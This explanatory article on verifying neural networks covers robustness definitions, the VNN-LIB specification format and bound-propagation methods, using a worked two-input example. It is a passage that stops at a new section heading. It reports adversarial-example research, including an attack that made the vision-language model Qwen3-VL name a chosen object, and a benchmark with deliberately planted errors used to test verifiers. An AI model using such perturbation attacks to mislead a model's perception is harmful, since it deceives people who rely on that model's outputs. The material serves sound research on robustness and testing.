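# Verifying neural networks whose outputs vary continuously under noise and error

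## What a neural network computes and what it means to verify one

Neural network verification means proving facts about the output of a neural network. A neural network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or the readings of an aircraft's sensors, and computes another list of numbers from it. Neither the inputs nor the computation is quite exact, because sensors pick up noise, computers round, and hardware has flaws. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that the output stays acceptable despite these errors for every input in some region, including inputs nobody has tried. Researchers have compared such programs in an annual competition since 2020. In the report on the latest round, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still describe the task as an open problem.

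### Layers, weights and labels

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) treats a network as a graph of simple operations on real numbers. Most of these operations are affine steps or activation functions. An affine step multiplies each incoming number by a constant, called a weight, then adds the results and one more constant. An activation function then applies a nonlinear operation to the sum. A popular choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which returns its input when the input is positive and 0 otherwise. The book's smallest example applies a ReLU to 2x + 1, which gives f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1). This function is 0 up to x = −0.5 and rises with slope 2 from there.

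Larger networks arrange these operations in layers. Numbers enter at the input layer, pass through one or more hidden layers and leave at the output layer. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a large collection of examples. Verification usually starts after training, when the weights are fixed. A network built from affine steps and ReLUs is piecewise linear, which means that its input space divides into finitely many regions and the output follows a single linear formula inside each one. The pieces join without gaps, so the function is continuous.

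Many networks are classifiers, which sort inputs into categories such as "dog" and "zebra". The last layer of a classifier produces one score per category, and the label is the category with the highest score. A function called softmax usually turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, so that people can read them as probabilities. The scores vary continuously with the input, but the label can change only by jumping from one category to another. For example, if the probabilities of "dog" and "zebra" shift from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, the label flips even though the output has barely changed. The margin, which is the winning score minus a competing one, measures how far an input is from such a flip.

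### A network small enough to check by hand

The running example has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1. It has two hidden units and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
y = h1 + h2

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The true range of y is the interval [0, 2]. A ReLU never returns a negative number, so y is at least 0. If both hidden units are positive, then y = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1, which is at most 2. If only one is positive, then y is either x1 + x2 or x1 − x2, and both are at most 2. If both are zero, so is y. Every value in the interval occurs, because when x2 = 0 the output is 2·max(0, x1), which runs from 0 to 2 as x1 runs from 0 to 1.

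### Proving and testing

Each row of the table is a test of one input. The argument by cases proves that y never exceeds 2. Adding more rows could not prove this, because the statement covers infinitely many inputs.

Formal verification means producing arguments of that kind, preferably by machine. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write the general problem as "for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x))", where f is the network, P describes the allowed inputs, and Q describes the acceptable outputs. In the running example, P could be "x1 and x2 lie in [−1, 1]" and Q could be "y ≤ 2". A counterexample is an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q. The oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, concerns a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. One of its properties, which has the same form, is that the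 output must not be "clear of conflict" if an intruder is straight ahead and approaching.

These statements are much weaker than "the network is correct", but for most networks nothing stronger is available. In 1949 Alan Turing proved that a small program computed the factorial function, which was possible because the factorial has an exact mathematical definition. Albarghouthi points out that recognising a cat or translating English into Hindi has no such definition, which is why people use neural networks for those jobs. People verifying these networks therefore have to choose particular properties to prove.

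The case against relying on tests is old in computing. In his 1988 talk *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra repeated that testing can demonstrate the presence of bugs but never their absence. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) showed the same limit in neural networks in *SoundnessBench*. They trained 26 networks to give wrong answers at 206 inputs they had chosen, and to resist small changes almost everywhere else. They then discarded every planted error that a strong automated search could find, so a tester using the same search would have found none of the 206 errors.

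### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier can report that a property holds, produce a counterexample, or stop without an answer. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the usual standards for judging verifiers. A verifier is sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true.

A verifier is typically incomplete because it computes an over-approximation, a set that is guaranteed to contain every possible output but may contain others. Many verifiers do this because finding the exact set of possible outputs takes a lot of computation. Suppose a verifier established only that y in the running example lies in [0, 4]. This is correct and proves y ≤ 5, but it leaves y ≤ 3 undecided, even though y ≤ 3 is true. All the methods covered in the survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) were sound and finished in finitely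 many steps, but only some were complete.

Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, recall that by Rice's theorem no tool can decide automatically, for every program, whether the program is correct. A tool has to give up full automation, generality or completeness. A verifier that handles only ReLU networks gives up generality but can be complete, because such a network has finitely many linear pieces and the verifier can in principle check them all. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), the developers of PyRAT, one of the competing tools, state that it is complete in this sense for ReLU networks "given enough time", which may be too long to be practical.

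Soundness matters more than completeness, because an incomplete verifier only wastes effort, while an unsound one produces guarantees that can't be relied on. The competition's scoring reflects this by giving 10 points for a correct answer, 0 for no answer and −150 for a wrong one, so one wrong answer cancels fifteen correct ones. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but there is no equally easy way to check a report that a property holds. When tools disagree, the organisers therefore put the burden of proof on the tool that reported a violation. If no tool finds a counterexample, a false proof can go undetected.

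A program that implements a sound verification method can still be unsound. Zhou and colleagues describe a benchmark in the 2023 competition on which the verifier Marabou reported success on every instance and nobody found a counterexample. The result later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver that Marabou relied on. Errors that Zhou and colleagues planted then exposed bugs in Marabou and two other leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT.

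### Parnas's argument from continuity

This effort would be hard to justify if continuity alone kept a system well behaved, and there is a respectable engineering argument that it nearly does. The argument starts from the contrast between continuous systems and ordinary software. In one of Dijkstra's examples, pressing a pencil a little harder makes the line a little thicker, whereas changing a single bit in a program can have drastic consequences.

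Dijkstra (1992), in *Why "heavy-weight" bits are unavoidable*, later gave a short proof that no encoding avoids this. If flipping any one bit of an n-bit memory moves the stored value by at most 1, then no two stored values can be more than n apart, because at most n flips turn any configuration into any other. But n bits can hold the numbers from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. With 8 bits, those numbers span a distance of 255, while the limit would be 8. Flipping some bits must therefore change the value by a large amount, unless engineers accept an exponentially larger memory.

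Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, built the contrast into an argument about trust. David Parnas, a software engineering researcher, had just resigned from a panel advising the United States on computing for missile defence, and wanted to explain why software is less reliable than other engineering products. The part about analogue systems runs as follows:

1. Analogue components have infinitely many stable states within a broad operating range, and continuous functions describe their behaviour there.
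2. Engineers understand the mathematics of continuous functions well.
3. A system that continuous functions describe can contain "no hidden surprises", because small changes in its inputs always cause correspondingly small changes in its outputs.
4. Careful design, backed by testing, keeps the components inside their operating range.
5. Analysis and testing together therefore give reliable systems.

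If a discrete system has few states, engineers can establish that it is reliable by testing them all. For a hybrid system, such as a circuit with a few diodes, they can list the operating states and apply continuous mathematics within each. Neither method works for software, because it has an enormous number of states and the functions that describe it are not continuous.

A ReLU network is a continuous function, which on this account should make it easier to verify. Like the circuit with diodes, it has parts that are either on or off, and it is linear once we know which ReLUs are on. The proof that y ≤ 2 used this method. But Parnas added that the number of operating states to distinguish is usually small, and in a ReLU network it can be very large. Two ReLUs allow at most four on/off patterns, while 300 allow up to 2³⁰⁰, a number with 91 digits.

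### Steepness and adversarial examples

The weak point is the third premise, particularly the word "correspondingly". Continuity means that we can keep the change in the output as small as we like by making the change in the input small enough. It doesn't limit how large the output change can be relative to the input change. If we multiply the first-layer weights in the running example by 1,000, the function is still continuous, but moving x1 from 0 to 0.001 with x2 at 0 now raises y from 0 to 2, which would surprise an engineer.

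Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter the label a network gave it. They found changes that people could hardly see, and called the altered images adversarial examples. In one experiment they used two small networks that read handwritten digits, with pixel brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors in either network. Distortions that the researchers computed for each network, averaging only about 0.06 in size, caused errors on every image, so testing with random noise alone would have made both networks seem robust.

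The distortions were not specific to one training run. The researchers enlarged one network's distortions to 0.1 and applied them to a second network of the same design, trained on entirely different images. The distortions caused a 43% error rate in the second network, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

The problem persists in networks built since 2013. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) is an attempt to explain it mathematically. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) attacked Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures and video. They counted an attack as successful only if the model's answers named the object they had chosen, confirmed that it was present and denied that the original object was there. The attack succeeded on 35.9% of video pairs when it changed each pixel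 by at most one of 256 brightness levels. Still images were harder to attack, with success rates of 8.7% at two levels and 38.2% at four. The attack used full access to the model's internals, and its distortions did not have to survive compression or rescaling, so the figures are a better measure of how steep the function is than of the danger from an outsider.

If a continuous network scores one class strictly above the others at some input, it also does so throughout some neighbourhood of that input. Szegedy and colleagues described the functions they studied as "fairly discontinuous" and suggested that adversarial examples might be rare yet dense, like the rational numbers among the reals, but neither can be literally true of a continuous network. Anyone relying on the network needs to know the size of the neighbourhood, which continuity alone does not determine. One way to get it is from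 a limit on how steeply the scores can change, called a Lipschitz constant. Szegedy and colleagues noted that a small enough limit rules out adversarial examples, while a large one does not prove that any exist.

Parnas's argument can still hold if its premises include a proven limit on how steeply the network's output changes with its input. Amplifier builders know the gain of their circuits because they chose it, but no one chooses the slopes of a trained network, so a limit on them has to be proven. The fourth premise also needs to change because it assumes a known operating range. Cordeiro and colleagues observe that there is usually no precise mathematical description of the inputs a network will receive in use.

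### Where disturbances come from

A perturbation is a change to the input, the weights or the arithmetic, usually limited to a stated size. Input noise is the most studied case. It may be random, as in a grainy photograph, or an adversary may have chosen it. The digit experiment shows how much the effects of these two kinds of noise can differ.

Most verification theory concerns the real-arithmetic network, which is the function computed without rounding. The deployed network runs in a finite number format, where results are rounded and even the order of additions can change the output. Urban and Miné note that a tool may be sound only for an idealised version of a program that uses real numbers, and that its makers should state this limit openly.

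Inexact weights change the function the network computes. Engineers often store weights with fewer digits to save memory, and faulty hardware can flip a bit, possibly one that greatly changes a weight's value. In the running example, if the weight on x1 in h1 drifts from 1 to just 1.01, the largest possible output becomes 2.01, so the property y ≤ 2 no longer holds.

Errors can also build up over time when a network controls something and its output affects its later inputs. Kaulen and colleagues distinguish closed-loop verification, which covers this case, from open-loop verification, which concerns a single pass through the network. Their closed-loop example is a network that drives a car and has to keep a safe distance over a period of time. A steering error too small to matter at one moment still changes the car's position when the network makes its next decision.

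## Stating a requirement for a continuous output

Before anyone can prove that a network withstands these disturbances, they have to state exactly which inputs the proof covers and which outputs are acceptable. For a network f, the statement usually has this form:

for all x in D, f(x) lies in S

This is the form "P(x) implies Q(f(x))" written in terms of sets. D contains the allowed inputs, which satisfy P, and S contains the acceptable outputs, which satisfy Q. In the running example, D is the square where x1 and x2 both lie between −1 and 1, and S is the set of numbers no greater than 2. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, by Seshia, Desai and colleagues, gives a slightly more general form in which Q depends on the input as well as the output, so S can vary with x.

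### The input region

The simplest region is a box, which has a separate interval for each input. When the inputs are physical measurements, engineers can take the intervals from the equipment's operating ranges. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), for example, takes its region for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks from the operating limits in the original benchmark.

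This doesn't work well for photographs, because most combinations of pixel values look like static and nobody can write down which ones are realistic. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the usual substitute is to draw a small region around each training input. The resulting proofs cover only the inputs inside those regions.

Such a region is usually a ball, the set of all inputs within a distance ε of a known input, called the centre. The ball's shape depends on the norm, the rule for measuring distance. The table shows the three common norms in the running example, with ε = 0.1 and centre (0.5, −0.25), where h1 = 0.25.

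| Norm | Distance between two inputs | Shape of the ball | Range of h1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | Largest change in any one coordinate | Square | 0.05 to 0.45 |
| L2 | Straight-line distance | Disc | about 0.11 to 0.39 |
| L1 | Sum of the changes in all coordinates | Diamond | 0.15 to 0.35 |

The L∞ ball gives the widest range because x1 and x2 can both change by the full 0.1 at once. The difference grows with the number of inputs. For images of 784 pixels, an L∞ ball of radius 0.1 contains images at an L2 distance of 2.8 from the centre, so a value of ε means little unless we know the norm.

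Some disturbances don't form a ball. In MetaRoom, one of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe, the disturbance is a small camera movement, such as a shift of 0.00001 metres. The designers found the lowest and highest value of each pixel during the movement and used the box with those limits. That box also contains images that no camera movement would produce. A proof for the whole box still covers the real images, but a counterexample might be one of the impossible ones.

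A region can also relate one input to another. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) includes the property that the advice is "clear of conflict" if an intruder approaches from behind at a lower speed. The speed condition compares two inputs, so no set of separate intervals can express it exactly.

### The acceptable outputs

For a single output, S is often an interval. With several outputs, it may be a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. For example, the outputs where the score for "dog" is at least the score for "zebra" form a half-space. If there are ten categories and "dog" must score highest, S is the overlap of nine half-spaces, one for each other category.

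If the output should be close to a target t, S is a tolerance band, the set of outputs y with |y − t| ≤ δ, where δ is the largest allowed error. In one competition benchmark, cGAN, a network generates a road image with a vehicle at a requested distance, then uses the image to estimate the vehicle's distance. The requested distance lies in a small range, and the estimate must lie in a slightly wider range with the same centre.

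The target can also vary with the input. In the LinearizeNN benchmark, simple linear formulas approximate a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. The benchmark requires the network's output to stay within a set allowance of the formula's value at the same input.

### Four definitions of robustness

A network is robust around an input if small changes to that input do little harm, but researchers define "little harm" in different ways. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, compared four definitions. Each is a condition on every input x within ε of a centre c:

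- Standard robustness: the output changes by at most a fixed amount, ‖f(x) − f(c)‖ ≤ δ.
- Lipschitz robustness: the output changes by at most L times as much as the input, ‖f(x) − f(c)‖ ≤ L·‖x − c‖.
- Classification robustness: the correct label has the highest score at x.
- Strong classification robustness: the correct label has a probability above some threshold η at x.

Only standard and Lipschitz robustness apply to outputs that are quantities, such as a steering angle, because the other two need labels.

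Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with δ = L·ε. In the running example, the centre is again (0.5, −0.25), with ε = 0.1 in the L∞ norm. Both hidden units are positive throughout this region, so y = 2·x1 and the output changes by at most twice as much as the input. The network is therefore Lipschitz robust there with L = 2, and standard robust with δ = 0.2.

Standard robustness doesn't imply Lipschitz robustness for a given L. For example, the one-input network g(x) = ReLU(1000x) − ReLU(1000x − 0.2) outputs 0 up to x = 0, rises to 0.2 at x = 0.0002 and then stays flat. Around x = 0 it is standard robust with δ = 0.2, but it is not Lipschitz robust with L = 2, which would limit the output at x = 0.0002 to 0.0004. Casadio and colleagues add that some standard-robust models are not Lipschitz robust for any L. This can't happen with a ReLU network, because it has finitely many linear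 pieces and therefore a steepest slope, but the L it needs may be too large to be useful.

Casadio and colleagues also tested the definitions on small networks that classify pictures of clothing, using the verifier Marabou on 200 test images with ε = 0.1. A network with ordinary training met standard robustness on 0.5% of the images. A network whose training penalised violations of Lipschitz robustness met standard robustness on all the images but Lipschitz robustness on none. Much of this contrast is due to the chosen limits on output change. With L = 10, Lipschitz robustness allowed a change of at most 10 × 0.1 = 1, while standard robustness allowed a change of 10. The researchers also concluded that Lipschitz robustness was not yet feasible for verifiers such as Marabou, so the lack of verified images may partly reflect the tool's limitations.

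Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness if η is above 0.5, because two labels can't both have more than half of the probability. With a lower threshold the implication fails. If η is 0.35 and three labels have probabilities 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15, the first label is above the threshold but less probable than the second.

### Where the definitions disagree

Neither standard nor classification robustness implies the other. Casadio and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical images of a handwritten 7, one that the network recognises confidently and one that it could easily mistake for a 9. The table shows what happens when a small perturbation changes the probability of "7", with a tolerance of δ = 0.1 on that probability.

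| Probability of "7" | Standard robustness | Classification robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 85% to 83% | holds | holds |
| 85% to 45% | fails | fails |
| 51% to 91% | fails | holds |
| 51% to 49% | holds | fails |

Casadio and colleagues argue that classification robustness gives the wrong result in both of the last two rows, because it allows a large, unjustified jump in confidence and rules out a tiny change in the probabilities for an image that really is ambiguous. They recommend avoiding it where possible. But if a machine acts on the label alone, a flip from "7" to "9" has the same consequences however little the probabilities moved.

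A large enough margin removes part of the conflict. If standard robustness limits the change in every score to δ, and the correct label's score at the centre exceeds every other score by more than 2δ, the label can't change, because the correct label's score can fall by at most δ and any other score can rise by at most δ. The clothing network with 100% standard robustness kept the correct label throughout the region on only 34% of images, which is possible because a tolerance of 10 on the scores is too loose to guarantee most labels.

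The definitions also differ when we apply them at every possible input, a requirement known as global robustness. If no change smaller than ε could alter a label, we could move between any two inputs in a box in steps smaller than ε without the label changing, so only a network that gives every input the same label would pass. Global standard robustness doesn't have this problem, because small changes in the output can add up over many steps. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a compromise called confidence-based robustness, which allows label changes only for inputs close to a boundary between labels.

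A practical drawback of Lipschitz robustness is that L is hard to choose. Casadio and colleagues ask what it would mean for a change in probabilities to be at most twice the distance between two images. The ratio may be easier to interpret for a controller, where it could be degrees of steering per metre of drift. Even for controllers, researchers may settle for the weaker definition. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) tests a drone controller around each training point with a fixed limit of L/ε on the output change. When ε is below 1, this limit is looser than the L·ε that Lipschitz robustness would imply.

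### Measuring how far a requirement is from failing

Quantitative semantics replaces a true-or-false answer with a signed number, so an engineer can see whether a requirement holds comfortably or only just. The number is positive if the requirement holds and negative if it fails, and its size measures the distance to the point where the answer would change. For "y ≤ 2.5" the number is 2.5 − y, and for a tolerance band of ±δ around t it is δ − |y − t|. For a classifier it is the smallest margin between the top class's score and another class's score.

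For a whole region, we take the lowest value over all inputs in D. The largest output of the running example is 2, so "y ≤ 2.5" has the value 0.5. "y ≤ 1.5" has the value −0.5, which occurs at the input (1, 1), so that input is a counterexample. "y ≤ 2" has the value 0, which means it is true but with no slack. The value also depends on how we write the inequality. "10y ≤ 25" means the same as "y ≤ 2.5", but its value is 5 instead of 0.5, so we can compare values only if the inequalities use the same scale.

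Signal temporal logic is a language for requirements on signals that change over time, and its quantitative semantics extends the same idea. Seshia and colleagues use it to specify an automatic braking system:

G [vehicle moving ⇒ distance to obstacle > Δ]

G means "at all times", the arrow means "implies", and Δ is the minimum safe distance. The value of a formula follows from the values of its parts:

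- "a > b" has the value a − b.
- "Not A" has the value of A with its sign reversed.
- "A and B" has the smaller of the two values, and "A or B" the larger.
- "A implies B" means "not A, or B", so it has the larger of B's value and minus A's value.
- "Always A" has the lowest value that A takes over time.

Suppose Δ is 5 metres and "moving" means faster than 0.5 metres per second. A car brakes and stops, and then a pedestrian steps towards it. The last column is the larger of 0.5 − speed and distance − 5.

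| Time (s) | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) | Distance − 5 | Value of the implication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 22.8 | 17.8 | 17.8 |
| 1 | 8 | 12.8 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| 2 | 3 | 7.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 0 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0 | 4.8 | −0.2 | 0.5 |

The formula's value over these five moments is the lowest entry, 0.5, so the requirement holds. At the end the pedestrian is closer than 5 metres, but the car has stopped. None of the rules can enlarge an error, so the requirement would still hold if every reading were wrong by less than 0.5 in its own unit. The choice of units matters because the 0.5 is a speed, while the 0.8 just above it is a distance. If the designers measured speed in kilometres per hour, the last two entries and the formula's value would all become 1.8.

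Near misses also matter when judges check counterexamples. The competition's organisers used to accept counterexamples that met the conditions only within a fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that loosening the conditions can create a counterexample where none existed, so a proof and a "counterexample" could both count as correct. Since 2026 the input has had to meet its conditions exactly. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but its answer no longer counts against a tool that reported a proof.

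### Three requirements from the competition

The benchmark collins_rul_cnn comes from the aerospace company Collins. Its networks estimate the remaining useful life of an aircraft component, such as a bearing or a hydraulic pump, from a series of sensor readings. Some requirements concern robustness around a known set of readings, with 2 to 16 of the inputs varying by 5% to 40%. Others concern monotonicity, meaning that the output moves in a consistent direction as an input rises, and use shifts of 5% to 20% from a known point. The rest are "if-then" requirements, under which the estimated life must lie in an expected range if the inputs lie in certain ranges.

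In ml4acopf, a network receives the demand for power on a grid and predicts a solution to AC optimal power flow, a standard optimisation problem about how to run the grid. A valid solution has to satisfy physical and engineering constraints. For example, the net power at each junction has to equal the total flow in the lines connected to it, and each line, generator and voltage has to stay within its limits. A trained network can't be expected to satisfy an exact equation at every input, so the requirement is that the worst violation stays within a tolerance while demand varies around a known case.

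In ml4acopf, a second part added to the network calculates the constraint violations from the predicted solution, so the requirement that the grid constraints nearly hold becomes an upper limit on an output. Its designers adjusted the size of the disturbance and the tolerance according to whether a simple automated attack could easily find a counterexample. This makes the test problems suitably difficult, but a proof at such a tolerance doesn't establish that a grid operator could accept a violation of that size.

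The benchmark monotonic_acasxu has 50 instances over 31 networks. Ladner and colleagues list it without describing the exact requirement, but Seshia and colleagues give the general form of monotonicity, which requires that f(a) ≤ f(b) whenever inputs a and b satisfy a ≤ b. The "≤" between inputs can stand for any suitable ordering. In a loan decision, for instance, a and b might be applicants who are identical except that b has a higher income.

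The running example is monotonic in x1, because raising x1 with x2 fixed never lowers either hidden unit. It isn't monotonic in x2, because with x1 at 0.5, the output falls from 1.5 to 1 when x2 rises from −1 to 0.

The local requirements in collins_rul_cnn start from a known point. The designers can calculate the output at that point in advance, so the verifier has to analyze only one run of the network. In this general form, both a and b vary, so the verifier has to analyze two runs at once.

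### Writing requirements for a verifier

Most verifiers read the requirement from a text file in a format called VNN-LIB and the network from a separate ONNX file. A VNN-LIB query describes a counterexample, so to prove y ≤ 2, the user asks for an input in the square with y > 2. The requirement holds if the verifier proves that no such input exists.

VNN-LIB 1.0 could refer to only one run of one network, with a single list of inputs and a single list of outputs. To compare two runs, people had to merge two copies of the network into one file. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that a verifier then can't use results about one copy when analysing the other, and that the merged file is not the one people deploy. LinearizeNN had a related problem because its tolerance band depends on the input, so it used a network altered to copy its inputs to its outputs. Version 1.0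 was also wordy. Cordeiro and colleagues report that a robustness requirement with a one-line mathematical definition took a couple of thousand lines for one image network.

*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced a version that removes many of these limits. A query can now declare several networks, each with several inputs and outputs, and can refer to values in hidden layers. A verifier can use the following lines to check whether the running example ever breaks monotonicity in x1. The full query would also include a version line and restrict every input to between −1 and 1.

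```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input A real [2])
  (declare-output B real [1]))
(declare-network f-copy
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input C real [2])
  (declare-output D real [1]))
(assert (<= A[0] C[0]))
(assert (== A[1] C[1]))
(assert (> B[0] D[0]))
```

Numbering starts at 0, so A[0] is x1 in the first run and C[0] is x1 in the second. The "equal-to" line specifies that both runs use the same network. The last three lines describe a violation, in which x1 is no larger in the first run and x2 is the same in both, but the first run's output is larger. No pair of inputs meets these conditions. If we swap input indices 0 and 1, the query tests x2 instead, and the inputs (0.5, −1) and (0.5, 0) are a counterexample.

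Requirements that relate two runs can also express a kind of robustness in which neither input is fixed. For image networks, *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* considers pairs of inputs that are close to each other and to a known image. In its largest setting, each pixel may differ by up to 12/256 from the known image and by up to 3/256 between the two inputs. A similar declaration, "isomorphic-to", links networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining.

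Some requirements still need workarounds. Version 2.0 supports only addition, subtraction and multiplication, so the sines and cosines in the power-grid constraints have to be part of the network.

Version 2.0 also requires the user to declare the number type. If the type is "float32", the query concerns 32-bit numbers with rounding. Declaring "real", as in the lines above, lets the verifier ignore rounding. Roy and colleagues included this option so that the many existing verifiers that assume real arithmetic could still use the format.

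## Computing a set that contains every possible output

To prove that f(x) lies in S for every x in D, a verifier must cover infinitely many inputs with a finite calculation. Bound propagation starts with a set that contains D and computes, for each layer in turn, a set that contains every value the layer could produce. The final set over-approximates the network's possible outputs. If it lies inside S, the property holds; otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

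The idea comes from abstract interpretation, a theory of program analysis that Cousot and Cousot introduced in the late 1970s. Urban and Miné describe its industrial use in Astrée, a tool that checks aircraft software for run-time errors and handles programs of a few million lines with very few false alarms. A typical neural network has no loops or pointers, but each neuron can make the approximation a little looser.

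### Intervals

The simplest version keeps a lowest and a highest value for every number in the network. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, split a network into elementary operations and give a rule for each one. The main rules are:

- To add two numbers, add their lower ends and add their upper ends.
- To multiply by a constant, multiply both ends, and swap them if the constant is negative.
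- To apply a ReLU, apply it to both ends.

In the running example, x1 and x2 both lie in [−1, 1]. The rules give [−2, 2] for x1 + x2 and for x1 − x2, then [0, 2] for h1 and h2, and finally [0, 4] for y. The true range of y is [0, 2].

Every step except the last is exact. The hidden unit h1 reaches 2 only at the input (1, 1), and h2 reaches 2 only at (1, −1), so they can't both be 2 at once. Separate intervals don't record which values occur together, so the final addition has to include this impossible pair. The same loss of precision can happen wherever a network combines numbers that depend on the same inputs, which is almost everywhere in a network. Computing the intervals takes only about as much computation as running the network twice.

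### Zonotopes

A zonotope keeps some of the information that intervals discard. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes it as a centre point plus a list of directions, called generators. Every point in the set is the centre plus some multiple, between −1 and 1, of each generator. In practice, the verifier writes every number in the network as a constant plus multiples of shared unknowns e1, e2 and so on, which each lie between −1 and 1.

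In the running example, x1 = e1 and x2 = e2, so the two sums are e1 + e2 and e1 − e2. No information is lost so far. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that an affine layer is always exact for zonotopes, because the verifier only has to apply the weights to the centre and the generators and add the constants to the centre.

A ReLU has a bend, which a zonotope can't follow. The verifier therefore encloses it between two parallel lines. If the input z lies between −2 and 2, then ReLU(z) lies between z/2 and z/2 + 1. The verifier uses the middle of this band and adds a new unknown for its width:

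h1 = 0.5 + 0.5·e1 + 0.5·e2 + 0.5·e3
h2 = 0.5 + 0.5·e1 − 0.5·e2 + 0.5·e4
y = 1 + e1 + 0.5·e3 + 0.5·e4

The e2 terms cancel, which cannot happen with intervals, and the upper bound falls from 4 to 3. The lower bound is −1, worse than the 0 from intervals, because the lower edge of the band goes below zero. A tool can compute both sets and take their overlap, [0, 3]. The remaining error comes from e3 and e4, which vary freely in the calculation even though x1 and x2 determine them in the real network.

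Each ReLU whose input range spans zero adds another unknown, so the list gets long in a large network. Albarghouthi mentions heuristics that limit the number of generators but lose some precision. Zonotopes remain common in current tools, including PyRAT and CORA, which came third and sixth in the 2026 competition.

### Linear bounds above and below each neuron

The two lines around a ReLU don't have to be parallel. Suppose its input z lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, give the bounds in this form:

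α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line passes through the origin, and every slope α from 0 to 1 is valid. If l is at least 0, the ReLU returns z, and if u is at most 0, it returns 0, so neither case needs an approximation. Neurons with l < 0 < u are called unstable.

In the running example l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is (z + 2)/2. Applying it to both hidden units gives

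y ≤ (x1 + x2 + 2)/2 + (x1 − x2 + 2)/2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3

In a deeper network, the verifier starts by writing the output as a linear expression in the last hidden layer. To find an upper bound, it makes the same substitution, replacing each neuron by its upper line if the coefficient is positive and by its lower line if the coefficient is negative. This produces a linear expression in the previous layer, and the verifier repeats the step until only the inputs are left. To compute l and u for a neuron, it first has to run the same procedure on that neuron, so loose bounds in early layers make the bounds in later layers looser.

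DeepPoly and CROWN are the best-known methods of this kind. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) describes DeepPoly as attaching four constraints to each neuron, two linear and two that form an interval. Somebody has to design such constraints for every type of operation and prove them sound. To automate part of this work, the paper uses a language model to propose bounds for functions such as HardSigmoid and a symbolic engine to check them and reject the unsound ones.

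The choice of α affects the lower bound on y. In the running example, using the same slope for both hidden units gives y ≥ 2α·x1, whose lowest value is −2α. The zonotope's band corresponds to α = 0.5, which gives a bound of −1, while α = 0 gives the exact bound of 0. CROWN picks each slope by a rule. Its optimised version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to improve the final bound. Since every slope between 0 and 1 is sound, the bound is valid whenever the optimisation stops.

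| Method | Bounds on y | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 to 4 | h1 and h2 can't both be 2 |
| Zonotope | −1 to 3 | e3 and e4 are not really free, and the band goes below zero |
| Linear bounds with α = 0 | 0 to 3 | The upper lines lie above the ReLUs |
| Exact range | 0 to 2 | Nothing |

Optimising α can't lower the upper bound of 3, because α doesn't appear in it. The approximation improves if the input region is small enough to keep the neurons stable. Both neurons are stable in the ball of radius 0.1 around (0.5, −0.25), so linear bounds recover y = 2·x1 exactly and give the true range, 0.8 to 1.2. Intervals give 0.6 to 1.4, which is too wide to prove that the output changes by at most 0.2.

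Ladner and colleagues describe SuperSimple, a competition entry that shows how well these methods work on their own. It looks for a counterexample, then tries CROWN, then α-CROWN, and reports "unknown" if all three are inconclusive. It came ninth out of thirteen tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses the same bounds and also splits the problem into cases when they aren't tight enough.

### The barrier for one neuron at a time

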